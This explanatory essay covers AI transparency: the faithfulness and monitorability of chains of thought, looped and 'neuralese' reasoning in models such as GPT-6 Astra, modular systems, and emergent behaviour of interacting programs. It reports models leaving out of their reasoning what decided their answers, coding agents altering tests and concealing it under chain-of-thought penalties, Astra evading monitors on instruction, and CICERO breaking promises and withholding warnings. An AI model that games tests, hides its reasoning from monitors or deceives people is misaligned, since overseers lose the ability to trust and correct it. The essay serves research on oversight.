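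Even accurate text can leave out a danger that the model never considered. People have driven species to extinction by clearing land without giving those species any thought. An AI planning a factory might similarly write nothing about harm to people downstream. Its overseers could ask about side effects or have other models look for them, but someone would still have to think of the right questions.

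### Do models use the reasoning they write?

Early experiments showed that a chain of thought can be convincing and still omit what decided the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their written reasoning gave other reasons for the choice without mentioning the pattern. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

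Lanham and colleagues edited models' reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after losing the second half of its reasoning, it probably didn't need that half. Anthropic's summary of this work, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, reports that models sometimes ignored what they had written, depending on the task and the size of the model. Larger models tended to ignore it more. Rewording made little difference, so the models didn't seem to be storing information in their exact choice of words.

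Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested something closer to Ought's design in a companion paper. A model split each question into sub-questions and answered them in separate calls that didn't include the rest of the problem. By the same kinds of test, its reasoning was much more faithful than an ordinary chain of thought. Its answers were less accurate, though still better than those it gave with no reasoning. When the model handled the sub-questions in a single text, the results fell between those for separate calls and those for an ordinary chain of thought.

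This trade-off plausibly arises because each call has limited context. A call asked only "Was this a randomised trial?" can't skew its answer towards a conclusion about iron, because its input doesn't show what the answer will be used for. But the call may also lack context it needs. For example, it can't judge whether a study's participants resemble the user without information about the user. These experiments used models from 2023, so the size of the trade-off may have changed.

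Models trained specifically to reason have the same weakness. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two such models hints about the answers to test questions. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often made up reasons for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

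Even when the percentages are low, the rest of the written reasoning may be real. Suppose a hint points to option C, so the model checks C first and finds a good argument for it. The text never mentions the hint, but the argument may still have affected the answer. In July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava showed that hints can influence written steps in this way. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful under other measures. Counting mentions is still useful, because someone reading the text to find out what influenced the answer would not learn about the hint.

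### When a task can't be done without writing

The models in the hint experiments didn't need to write anything to pick the suggested option. Harder tasks may require writing, because an ordinary transformer passes each word through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take before it has to write something down.

Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before, and a model has 100 layers that can each do one step. One pass through the model completes at most 100 steps, so the calculation takes at least ten passes. The model has to write down its intermediate results and read them back at least nine times, so the written results are a necessary part of the calculation.

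Tomek Korbak makes this argument in the 2025 talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. He adds that models tend to write out their plans even when they don't have to, and often fail to keep information out of the text when told to. In July 2025, Korbak and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations jointly recommended that developers monitor chains of thought, while accepting that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. They also warned that chains of thought might not remain monitorable, and asked companies to consider how their design decisions would affect this.

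There was good evidence that the text helped. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure success. They found that a monitor that reads the chain of thought catches reward hacking far more effectively than one that sees only actions and outputs. GPT-4o was an effective monitor even though it was weaker than the model it monitored.

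### Rewarding good reasoning can backfire

If a chain of thought reveals that a model is cheating, it is tempting to penalise such text during training. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point when its program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, while secretly altering the tests always works. The developers subtract 0.8 whenever the chain of thought admits to cheating. The average rewards are

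honest attempt: 0.4

cheating and admitting it: 1 − 0.8 = 0.2

cheating without admitting it: 1

With the penalty, an agent does better by being honest than by cheating openly, but it does best by cheating without saying so. Baker and colleagues found that agents given too much of this training kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their chains of thought.

OpenAI therefore tries not to train on the chain of thought. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that if training rewards only the results, it does not directly reward concealing anything in the text. Pachocki writes that this is partly why the company hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, from users. A company that showed the text to customers would be under pressure to make it presentable.

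This conflicts with Ought's advice to judge every step in training, but less than it seems to. In the coding example, the agent benefits from cheating silently because it earns a point for passing the tests. If training rewarded only steps that a judge approved of, altering the tests would earn nothing unless the judge mistook it for a sensible step. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* notes that this idea is now also called MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". However, a system trained this way can't easily learn a method that works better than its judges realise.

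Process supervision has worked in mathematics, where people can tell whether a step is valid. In 2023, OpenAI trained one model to grade each step of a solution and another to grade only final answers, and the first picked out correct solutions much more reliably. But *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* said that nobody knew how far the result would apply outside mathematics. OpenAI has trained its later reasoning models mainly on outcomes, as Pachocki describes.

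Leaving the text alone is also getting harder, because reasoning models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. This is a bigger problem for a scaffold like the one in the iron example, whose reasoning consists almost entirely of messages between calls. Any training that rewards those messages for their effect on the final answer can change the text that people are supposed to read.

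### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A second pressure comes from efficiency. At each step a model computes a hidden state h and then chooses one word from it. Most of what h contained doesn't survive in that word. Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta introduced in December 2024, skips the word:

ordinary reasoning: next input = the vector for the word chosen from h

Coconut: next input = h

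A hidden state can represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written word commits the model to one. In tests on a small model, Coconut beat written reasoning on a logic task that required searching through many paths, but did worse on school mathematics. People call reasoning in hidden states "neuralese". If the calls in the iron example exchanged hidden states, the scaffold would still have the same five steps, but anyone reading the messages would find lists of numbers.

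Looped transformers reach a similar result by another route. They run a block of layers several times before writing the next word:

x ← f(x), repeated k times

Here x is the hidden state and f is the block. A model that ran all of its 100 layers ten times could finish the 1,000-step calculation without writing anything down. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, Kahn (2026) reports that looped models in some studies matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. This saving gives companies a strong reason to use looped models.

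OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses loops in part of its architecture. The loops let the model think for longer before it produces each word of its chain of thought, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*. Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the loops so that the reasoning stayed legible.

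Astra still writes a chain of thought, and every transformer does some work between words, so the change is one of degree. Several experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard with technical specifications. Such a standard could limit the number of steps a model may take between words, which people could check from the architecture alone.

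Designers could also do the opposite and build models that have to put more of their reasoning into text, as *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes. Lanham had suggested a simple way to do this in 2022, by giving the model fewer layers and letting it make up for them by writing more. The argument about the 1,000-step calculation would then apply to easier tasks too.

### How much can people still read in GPT-6 Astra?

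On the day it released Astra, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability here means how well a monitor can work out what a model did, and why, from the record it is given.

OpenAI measures it with tests from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In one type, the researchers add something to a task, such as a hint, and a second model reads the record and judges whether the addition influenced the answer. The score is

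share of real cases the monitor catches × share of other cases it correctly clears

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every real case but scores 0.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors reading only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of text. The main reason is that Astra's chains of thought are shorter, more often empty, and more likely to leave out the evidence a monitor needs. On several tests, the gap largely closed when the two models wrote the same amount.

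Passing information in natural language didn't make the system transparent on two tests. In one, which used health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of the opinion. Turpin and colleagues found much the same in 2023. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so they contained some of the information missing from the chain of thought.

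Astra can also do far more without any written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which suggest that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning, because fewer tasks are now hard enough to require it.

Korbak's other reason for optimism has weakened even more. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the models' lack of control as reassuring. OpenAI tests control by asking a model to solve a problem while following an arbitrary rule in its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought of around 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 succeeded 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When asked to think about anything except the question, Astra described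 sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning, then correctly answered with the name of a historical official. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to.

These results are consistent with the argument about necessity. Naming an official only requires recall, which a model can do without writing anything. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. A chain of thought may therefore still be good evidence about a long, difficult plan, but an empty or innocent one is much weaker evidence about anything the model could do without writing out its reasoning.

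More text doesn't always help a monitor, either. Exame describes a simulation in which AISI used a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI hasn't published the number of cases or an explanation. The written reasoning may have made the violations sound acceptable, much as people in the HIVE study tended to believe wrong predictions that came with explanations. In OpenAI's broader tests, monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those with only the actions, so the AISI result may be specific to that setting.

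Loops are probably not the whole cause of the decline. OpenAI is quite confident that they don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. They could still explain the growth in what Astra can do without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found in November that some architectural changes affect this ability, but so does better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Most of these are ordinary ways of making a model more capable, and OpenAI expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve.

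OpenAI says it won't accept a loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds other ways to check how its models behave in new situations. It is working on monitors that read a network's hidden states as well as its text. These monitors might catch what the text leaves out, but building them requires people to interpret the hidden states, which written reasoning was supposed to make unnecessary.

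## Does splitting a system into modules remove opacity or move it?

In a modular system, each part has its own function and a defined interface to the others. Modules can pass each other text, labels, numbers or planned actions, with ordinary code connecting them. But each module may still be an unreadable neural network, so it isn't obvious how much splitting a system up helps people understand it.

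### Several black boxes instead of one

Suppose a system has to judge whether the sentence "All the dogs are black" is true of a photograph. One large network answers "true", which is wrong, and nobody can tell why. A modular system could run this program instead:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

The `find` module marks the dogs, `filter` keeps the black ones, and the program compares the two counts. If the photograph shows three dogs and `find` marks only two, an engineer can see the mistake and retrain that module. Each module may itself be a black box, but people know what it receives and where its output goes. With the single network, they can see only the photograph, the sentence and the answer.

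Separate modules also limit which abilities a system can combine. A network trained only to mark objects in photographs does not learn how to persuade people. Users might not notice any difference between a modular system and a single network, so modules could add transparency with little loss of usefulness. But developers have mostly built single networks. DeepMind's Gato (2022), for example, used the same parameters for many tasks.

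In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon explained why people can understand some complex systems in pieces. He called a system nearly decomposable if its subsystems interact only weakly. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours, the cubicles within a room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ. One thermometer per room is then enough to describe temperatures throughout the building.

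Splitting a system into modules can greatly reduce how much people have to understand. If 100 parts all interact with each other, there are 4,950 pairs to understand. If they form ten modules of ten parts, with one channel between each pair of modules, there are 450 pairs inside the modules and 45 channels between them. Simon also describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting, because they could then set the dials one at a time. Engineers benefit in the same way when they can check a module's output separately.

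But Simon also noted that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all conceivable systems, though they are common in nature. Dividing an AI system into modules doesn't make the interactions between them weak.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applied a modular view to AI as a whole, whereas earlier studies had usually pictured a superintelligent system as a single mind pursuing goals. He proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a large and growing collection of systems that each perform tasks, including developing new services. Together they could do everything people expect from a general AI. In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he called the idea "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

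Sotala (2020) defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A superintelligent translator would qualify, even though it would need a detailed understanding of the world. A module with a narrow job can therefore contain a great deal of unreadable knowledge, which is a weakness if the aim is transparency. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his model fits today's reality "quite well", but that language models had diverged far from anything he anticipated. One language model can now provide hundreds of services with the same parameters, so separate services don't necessarily mean separate modules.

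### Three places where opacity can remain

The program about dogs comes from research on neural module networks, in which a parser turns a sentence into a program and small neural networks carry out its steps. Developers usually train these modules together on the final answer alone. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether each module then does the job it is named for. The systems in the paper show how the real reasoning can end up inside a module, in the signals between modules, or in the component that assigns the work.

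A module may internally do work meant for another. If `count` receives the picture's visual features as well as the output of `find`, it can learn to find the dogs itself. The answer may then be right even if `find` marks the wrong parts of the picture.

The signals can carry extra information too. In the phrase "red car", the numbers for "car" reflect some of the surrounding words, so they may also encode "red". `find[car]` can then mark only the red cars, so `filter[red]` removes nothing.

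The parser's choice of modules can also hide reasoning. For questions about written passages, Subramanian and colleagues added a module called `extract-answer`, which goes straight from the text to an answer. When the parser chooses it, the readable program has only one step, which doesn't show how the system reached the answer. The same problem affects the 2026 robot system in which a large model chooses among readable tools.

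To measure faithfulness, experts marked what each module should output for 536 examples with photographs. The score combines the share of a module's marks that were correct with the share of the correct objects that it marked. It runs from 0 to 1, but no system could score above 0.89 overall, because the object detector that supplied the candidate boxes missed some objects.

| System | Answers right | Faithfulness |
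|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without modules | 71.7% | Not applicable |
| `count` also sees the visual features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` only adds up the probabilities it receives | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| `count` also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| As above, with two changes to training and inputs | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate modular system was almost as accurate as the ordinary network, but its modules rarely did the tasks they were named for. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but `count` still returned the correct number, three. The researchers had supplied correct programs for all the photographs, so the parser didn't cause the problem.

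The two changes in the last row were to train `find` and `filter` first on questions with labelled objects, and to hide the rest of the sentence from each module. Hiding the sentence helped in a case where `find[llamas]` had marked no llamas, probably because the word "eating" in its input had limited the search to llamas that were eating. The changes made the modules much more faithful, but they still scored about half the maximum.

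Changes that made modules more faithful sometimes lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it. On the written passages, removing `extract-answer` made the other modules more faithful but lowered the system's score from 63.5 to 60.8. Training some modules on their correct outputs improved faithfulness and raised the score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The same training raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 on questions that required operations missing from the training questions. In similar tests with photographs, however, the least faithful system tended to do best. People therefore can't count on developers to make modules faithful for the sake of performance.

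### Do modules specialise on their own?

People may not need to assign each module's job in advance if training divides the work sensibly and they can identify each module's role afterwards. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested this in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* with about 20,000 networks on artificial problems whose correct division was known. Each problem had between 2 and 32 rules, and the input included a label for the rule to apply. For example, given 1 and 2, the correct answer would be 3 under an addition rule and 2 under a multiplication rule.

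The modular systems had one module per rule. Each module m proposed an answer yₘ, and the system combined the proposals using weights pₘ that added up to 1:

answer = p₁y₁ + p₂y₂ + … 

Some large language models use a related design called a mixture of experts. Ideally, each rule would have its own module, with a weight of 1 whenever that rule applied. Mittal and colleagues built one version this way by hand, while the other versions had to learn the weights during training.

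The hand-assigned version won most of the comparisons, so specialisation was both possible and useful. Training didn't find it, though. Some modules did the work for several rules while others did almost nothing, a problem known as collapse. For R equally common rules, one measure of it is

collapse = 1 − R × (share of the work done by the least-used module)

With four modules that each do a quarter of the work, the score is 1 − 4 × ¼ = 0. If one module does nothing, the score is 1. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew. Basing the weights only on the rule's label helped somewhat but didn't solve the problem.

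The modular systems usually did better than a single network, but only slightly, and with few rules the single network was sometimes better. These were simple problems, and Mittal and colleagues didn't tune the training settings for each system, so better training might do more. They suggest methods such as load balancing, which encourages a system to use all its modules. That could prevent collapse without making the modules readable. In their tests, a system that chose modules at random used them all equally, but none specialised.

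### CICERO's readable plans

Meta's CICERO (2022) is a more ambitious modular system, with an interface that people can read. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, make promises they don't have to keep, and then all move at the same time.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, gave planning and conversation to separate modules. A strategy engine predicts what every player will do, based on the board and the conversations, and chooses CICERO's moves. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes the messages. The strategy engine controls the language model through "intents", which are lists of moves planned for CICERO and for the player it is writing to. One such move is

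```
NTH S BEL - HOL
```

which means that the unit in the North Sea supports the unit in Belgium as it moves to Holland. CICERO played 40 online games against 82 people, and its average score was more than double theirs.

The intents let people check whether a message fits the plan behind it, and change the plan to see whether the message changes. Bakhtin and colleagues tried three intents in the same position and got quite different messages that matched the intents. Experts judged messages in 126 situations and found 93% consistent with the plan, compared with 83% for a version without intents.

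CICERO also had a filter for messages that contradicted the plan, but in a separate test it caught only 65% of them and removed 24% of all messages. If these figures applied to ordinary play, about 3% of the messages CICERO sent would still have contradicted its plan. An intent also shows only what the strategy engine chose. The engine relies on neural networks to estimate how good a position is, and the intent doesn't show how they did so.

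### Was CICERO honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled CICERO's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful". Mike Lewis, one of its creators, said it was "designed to never intentionally backstab", according to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, disputes this, accusing CICERO of breaking deals, telling outright lies and making a commitment it never intended to keep. In one game, CICERO attacked Russia despite their agreement, then explained that it had expected Russia to betray it.

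CICERO's design allows it to break promises in several ways. It recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, so a promise can match the plan when CICERO makes it but no longer match an hour later. Promises about future turns are even less reliable, because the future moves in an intent come from a model that imitates human players, not from the strategy engine. The filter also misses some messages that contradict the current plan.

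The formula for choosing moves shows how little a promise counts. CICERO picks the action a with the largest value of

u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a)

Here u(a) is the expected value of the action, and τ(a) is the probability that a model of human play gives it after reading the conversation. Suppose CICERO has promised not to attack, and that model gives a probability of 90% to keeping the promise and 1% to attacking. The promise then adds

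0.003 × ln(0.90 / 0.01) = 0.0135

in favour of keeping it. CICERO will attack if that raises its expected value by more than 0.0135, which is just over one percentage point if u is a share of the total score. This is a real advantage of the modular design, because people can see from one line that CICERO will give up a promise for a small gain. In a single network trained to play and talk, they would have to find this out by experiment.

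CICERO can also mislead people without saying anything false. Another filter estimates how the other players would react to each possible message, then removes messages that would lower the expected value of CICERO's planned move. The filter would usually remove a warning that CICERO is about to attack, so the player it plans to attack receives messages that fit the plan but don't mention the attack.

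*AI Deception* partly disagrees with Meta's researchers about what counts as dishonesty. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) judges a system by what it causes others to believe, whatever its builders intended. It therefore counts CICERO as deceptive, while accepting that the builders neither intended nor expected this. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) compares CICERO with human players over two dozen new games and finds it less deceptive and less persuasive than they were. People lie a lot in Diplomacy, so being less deceptive than they were doesn't make CICERO honest.

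A record of CICERO's intents could settle much of the dispute about particular messages, because it would show whether CICERO planned to keep a promise when it made it. The players saw only the messages, so they couldn't tell a lie from a later change of plan. But even a complete record would show only whether each message matched the plan at that moment. Whether CICERO can be trusted depends on how its plans change over a whole game, and people can learn that only by studying the modules together.

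### How much can an interface carry?

An interface that can take N different values carries at most log₂ N bits per use, which limits how much information can pass through it unnoticed.

| What one module passes to another | Calculation | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten labels | log₂ 10 | About 3.3 bits |
| 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 200 × log₂ 100,000 | About 3,300 bits |
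| 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 bits |

CICERO's intents are closer to the labels. If two players have five units each and each unit has 20 possible orders, their moves for one turn carry at most 10 × log₂ 20, or about 43 bits.

These are upper limits, which a module would reach only by using every possible value equally often. Most sequences of 200 tokens are gibberish, so ordinary text carries far less than 3,300 bits. The numbers inside a neural network are also partly redundant, and small changes in them may not affect the next module.

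A narrow interface is easier to audit because people can examine every value it can take. If it passes one of ten labels, they can collect examples of each and write code that specifies exactly what happens next. Nobody can do this for 200 tokens, which allow 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different messages, but people can at least read each message. They may still miss information hidden in the wording. If a message has 20 places where either of two synonyms would do, the choice of words can carry 20 extra bits, enough to distinguish more than a million hidden signals. If the interface passes 4,096 numbers, people can't read the message without separate tools for interpreting it.

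The limit applies to each use, so the number of uses also matters. A module that sends one of ten labels 1,000 times can produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences, the same number as a single message of 200 tokens. If the receiving module remembers earlier labels, an auditor has to look for patterns in the whole sequence.

Narrow interfaces can lower performance by cutting off useful information. When `count` no longer received the visual features, the modular system's accuracy fell from 71.2% to 68.4%, although its `count` module was also much simpler. CICERO's intents covered only moves, and Bakhtin and colleagues said this limited its ability to ask questions, explain its actions or reveal information strategically. They considered intents that also specified a message's tone or other players' moves, but these would have been harder to label in the training data and harder for the strategy engine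 to choose.

A small limit on how much information a module can send also doesn't ensure that the information is correct. A module that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" sends one bit, but that output can still be wrong, and nobody can tell why from the bit alone.

### When moving opacity is worth it

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to draw up staff rotas. The network receives a list of nurses and shifts and returns a rota. Ordinary code then checks that every shift has enough nurses and that nobody works two shifts at once. The network can't send emails or change patients' records. Nobody knows how it finds a good rota, but that hardly matters for the rules the code checks, because a rota that breaks one never reaches the staff.

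This works because the task is narrow, something other than the network can check the result, and the network has little access to anything else. If the rules don't mention fairness, the network can give one nurse every night shift and still pass the check. If it could also email staff to ask them to swap shifts, checking the rota would no longer cover everything it does. The check also has to be independent, because a second neural network trained on the same data might accept the same bad rotas.

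CICERO only partly meets these conditions. Its language model has limited access because it can't move units, but its messages still influence people, and the filters miss some bad messages. Software can check whether the strategy engine's moves are legal, but not whether they are wise or fair to an ally. These gaps are acceptable in a board game, where mistakes do little harm.

The component that assigns the work usually needs the most care. In a general assistant, it has to interpret any request, nobody has a simple test for whether it chose the right module, and it can use whatever access those modules have. Replacing one large network with ten small ones gains little if an equally opaque network decides what they all do. A better design uses fixed, readable code to assign the work, as in the iron scaffold, and neural networks for steps whose results people can check.

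## Why can a system of well-understood parts behave in ways nobody understands?

A system has system-level opacity when people understand each part but can't explain or predict what the parts do together. This can happen even if every part is a short program that anyone could read, because the system's behaviour also depends on how the parts affect one another.

In spring 2011, two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, a biology book from 1992. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out why by watching the prices change. Each seller seemed to be using a program with one rule:

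```
seller A's price = 0.9983 × seller B's price
seller B's price = 1.270589 × seller A's price
```

Seller A wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Seller B had better reviews and, Eisen guessed, didn't own a copy, so its price had to cover the cost of buying one from somebody else. Both rules make sense on their own. But when each program had responded to the other once, both prices had been multiplied by

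0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

So the prices rose by about 27% per cycle, and a cycle took about a day. At that rate, a $100 price passes $23 million in 52 cycles. Seller B's price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day seller A's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and seller B's program followed with $134.97.

The mistake is in the combination of the two lines of code, not in either one alone. If seller B had multiplied by 1.001 instead, the product of the two multipliers would have been just below 1, and both prices would have fallen slowly. Whether seller A's rule was safe depended on a number in seller B's program.

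This is an easy case, though, because anyone who knew both rules could have found the problem with one multiplication. The sellers missed it because each knew only one of the rules. The case doesn't show whether a system can stay opaque to someone who can see every part.

### Why a forest is harder to explain than a tree

Computer scientists have proved that a system of well-understood parts can behave in ways nobody understands, at least for some questions. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) measures how hard a model is to explain by how much computation it takes to answer questions about one of its decisions. For example, if a model refuses someone a loan, they might ask for the smallest change that would have led to approval, or whether their high debt was enough on its own to guarantee refusal.

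In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) ask the same questions about ensembles, which are groups of models that vote. A forest is an ensemble of decision trees. In this table, "easy" means that the time needed to answer the question grows moderately with the size of the model. "Hard" means that no method is fast in every case, unless some widely held beliefs in computer science are wrong.

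| Question about one decision | One tree | One linear model | Neural network | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Do these facts guarantee it? | Easy | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Even harder | Even harder |
| How many cases that share these facts get the same result? | Easy | Hard | Hard | Hard |

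The last two columns are identical. By this measure, a forest of readable trees is as hard to explain as a neural network.

To check whether high debt guarantees refusal in a single tree, a computer follows every branch that an applicant with high debt could take and looks at the answers at the ends, called leaves. If the tree has 100 leaves, it has at most 100 answers to check. In a forest, the same applicant reaches one leaf in every tree, and the result depends on the combination. With k trees of m leaves each, there are up to

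mᵏ combinations

Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, which a computer can check quickly. A hundred trees with 8 leaves each give more than 10⁹⁰, although a person could read any one of those trees in seconds. Bassan and colleagues prove that making the trees small doesn't help in general, but fixing the number of trees makes all of the four questions easy again except the third, which is hard even for one tree. They advise people who need explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones.

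Even two linear models can be hard to understand in combination. Suppose a warehouse ships an order automatically only if it passes two rules. One requires the items to weigh at least 9,137 grams in total, and the other requires at most 9,137 grams. Each rule is easy to apply, but together they accept only orders that weigh exactly 9,137 grams. To find out whether any selection from 60 different items would qualify, someone might have to check 2⁶⁰ selections, or about a billion billion. There are shortcuts when the weights are small whole numbers, but nobody knows one that is fast for every list of weights. This puzzle is called subset sum, and Bassan and colleagues base some of their proofs on it.

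These results are about worst cases, and software often works well on the forests people use in practice. They also concern single decisions and measure computing time, not human understanding. A computer can quickly answer most of these questions about a decision tree with 10,000 nodes, which no person could take in. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. But the proofs do show that reading every part, even with a computer's help, may not be enough to answer a simple question about the whole.

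### Features that work until they meet

Telephone engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s, when exchanges began to offer many optional services. Suppose a father blocks calls from his home phone to a premium-rate line. His daughter rings a friend whose phone forwards all calls to that line, and the exchange connects her. Both features worked as designed, since the first stopped anyone from dialling the number and the second redirected the friend's calls.

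Engineers call this feature interaction. A telephone exchange with 500 features has 124,750 pairs to test, and some problems appear only when three features are active together, so there are also about 20.7 million combinations of three. Testers also have to know what the right result would be. Here, somebody first has to decide whether "block" means that the phone can't dial the number or can't be connected to it.

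In machine learning the parts can also adapt to each other's faults. Suppose a bank uses one model to estimate applicants' incomes and another to decide on loans. The first model's estimates are $5,000 too high. The second, which learned from those estimates, approves people whose estimated income is at least $35,000, so in effect it requires a true income of $30,000. An engineer then corrects the first model. Somebody who earns $32,000 is now estimated to earn $32,000 instead of $37,000, and the bank refuses them. The correction has made the system worse, and it will stay that way until somebody retrains the second model.

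*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) examines this problem in a system that captions photographs. One component detects what is in the picture, another writes possible captions, and a third ranks them. The researchers had people correct a component's output by hand, then looked at how the final caption changed. This shows what a better component would achieve without anyone having to build it. Failures are hard to blame on a single component, they argue, partly because of "non-monotonic error propagation", meaning that fixing an error in one place can make the final result worse. For example, if the detector correctly adds "oven" to its list, the caption writer might mention a pizza that isn't there, because ovens in its training data mostly appeared with pizza.

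This complicates one of the main arguments for modules, that engineers can find the faulty one and repair it. They may well find it, but they can't assume the repair will help until they have tested the whole system again.

### Markets full of simple programs

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. According to US regulators, this "flash crash" began when a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price.

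That rule is sensible if high volume means many buyers. That afternoon, much of the volume came from high-frequency trading programs that bought contracts and almost immediately resold them to each other. If the volume is 10,000 contracts a minute, the selling program sells 900. If other programs pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, it sells 3,600, even though there are no new buyers. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

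Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found that these traders hadn't changed their behaviour as prices fell. The programs' usual behaviour had become harmful in that market. Investigators had detailed trading records and still needed almost five months to publish their explanation, which some researchers dispute. In 2015, American prosecutors accused a trader in London of contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel.

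The selling program followed a fixed rule. Programs that learn can produce joint behaviour that nobody put into either of them. Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two programs repeatedly set prices and learned from their profits. Each kept a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the long-run profit from charging price a after the two sellers charged the prices s in the last round. After each round, a program updated one entry:

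Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [profit + δ × the best Q(s′, a′)]

Here α sets how fast the program learns, δ sets how much weight it gives later profits, s′ is the new pair of prices, and a′ is any price it could charge next. With 15 possible prices there are 225 pairs of earlier prices, so the table has 3,375 numbers. The table is much easier to inspect than a neural network.

The programs typically learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high level. Human cartels punish members who undercut them in the same way, but the programs could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

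Someone who read one table could see that its program responds to a low price with a low price, which looks like ordinary competition. This response works as a punishment only because the other program has learned to go back to high prices afterwards, which is recorded in the other table. But learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a simplified market, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about how often this happens in real markets.

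### When the parts are AI agents

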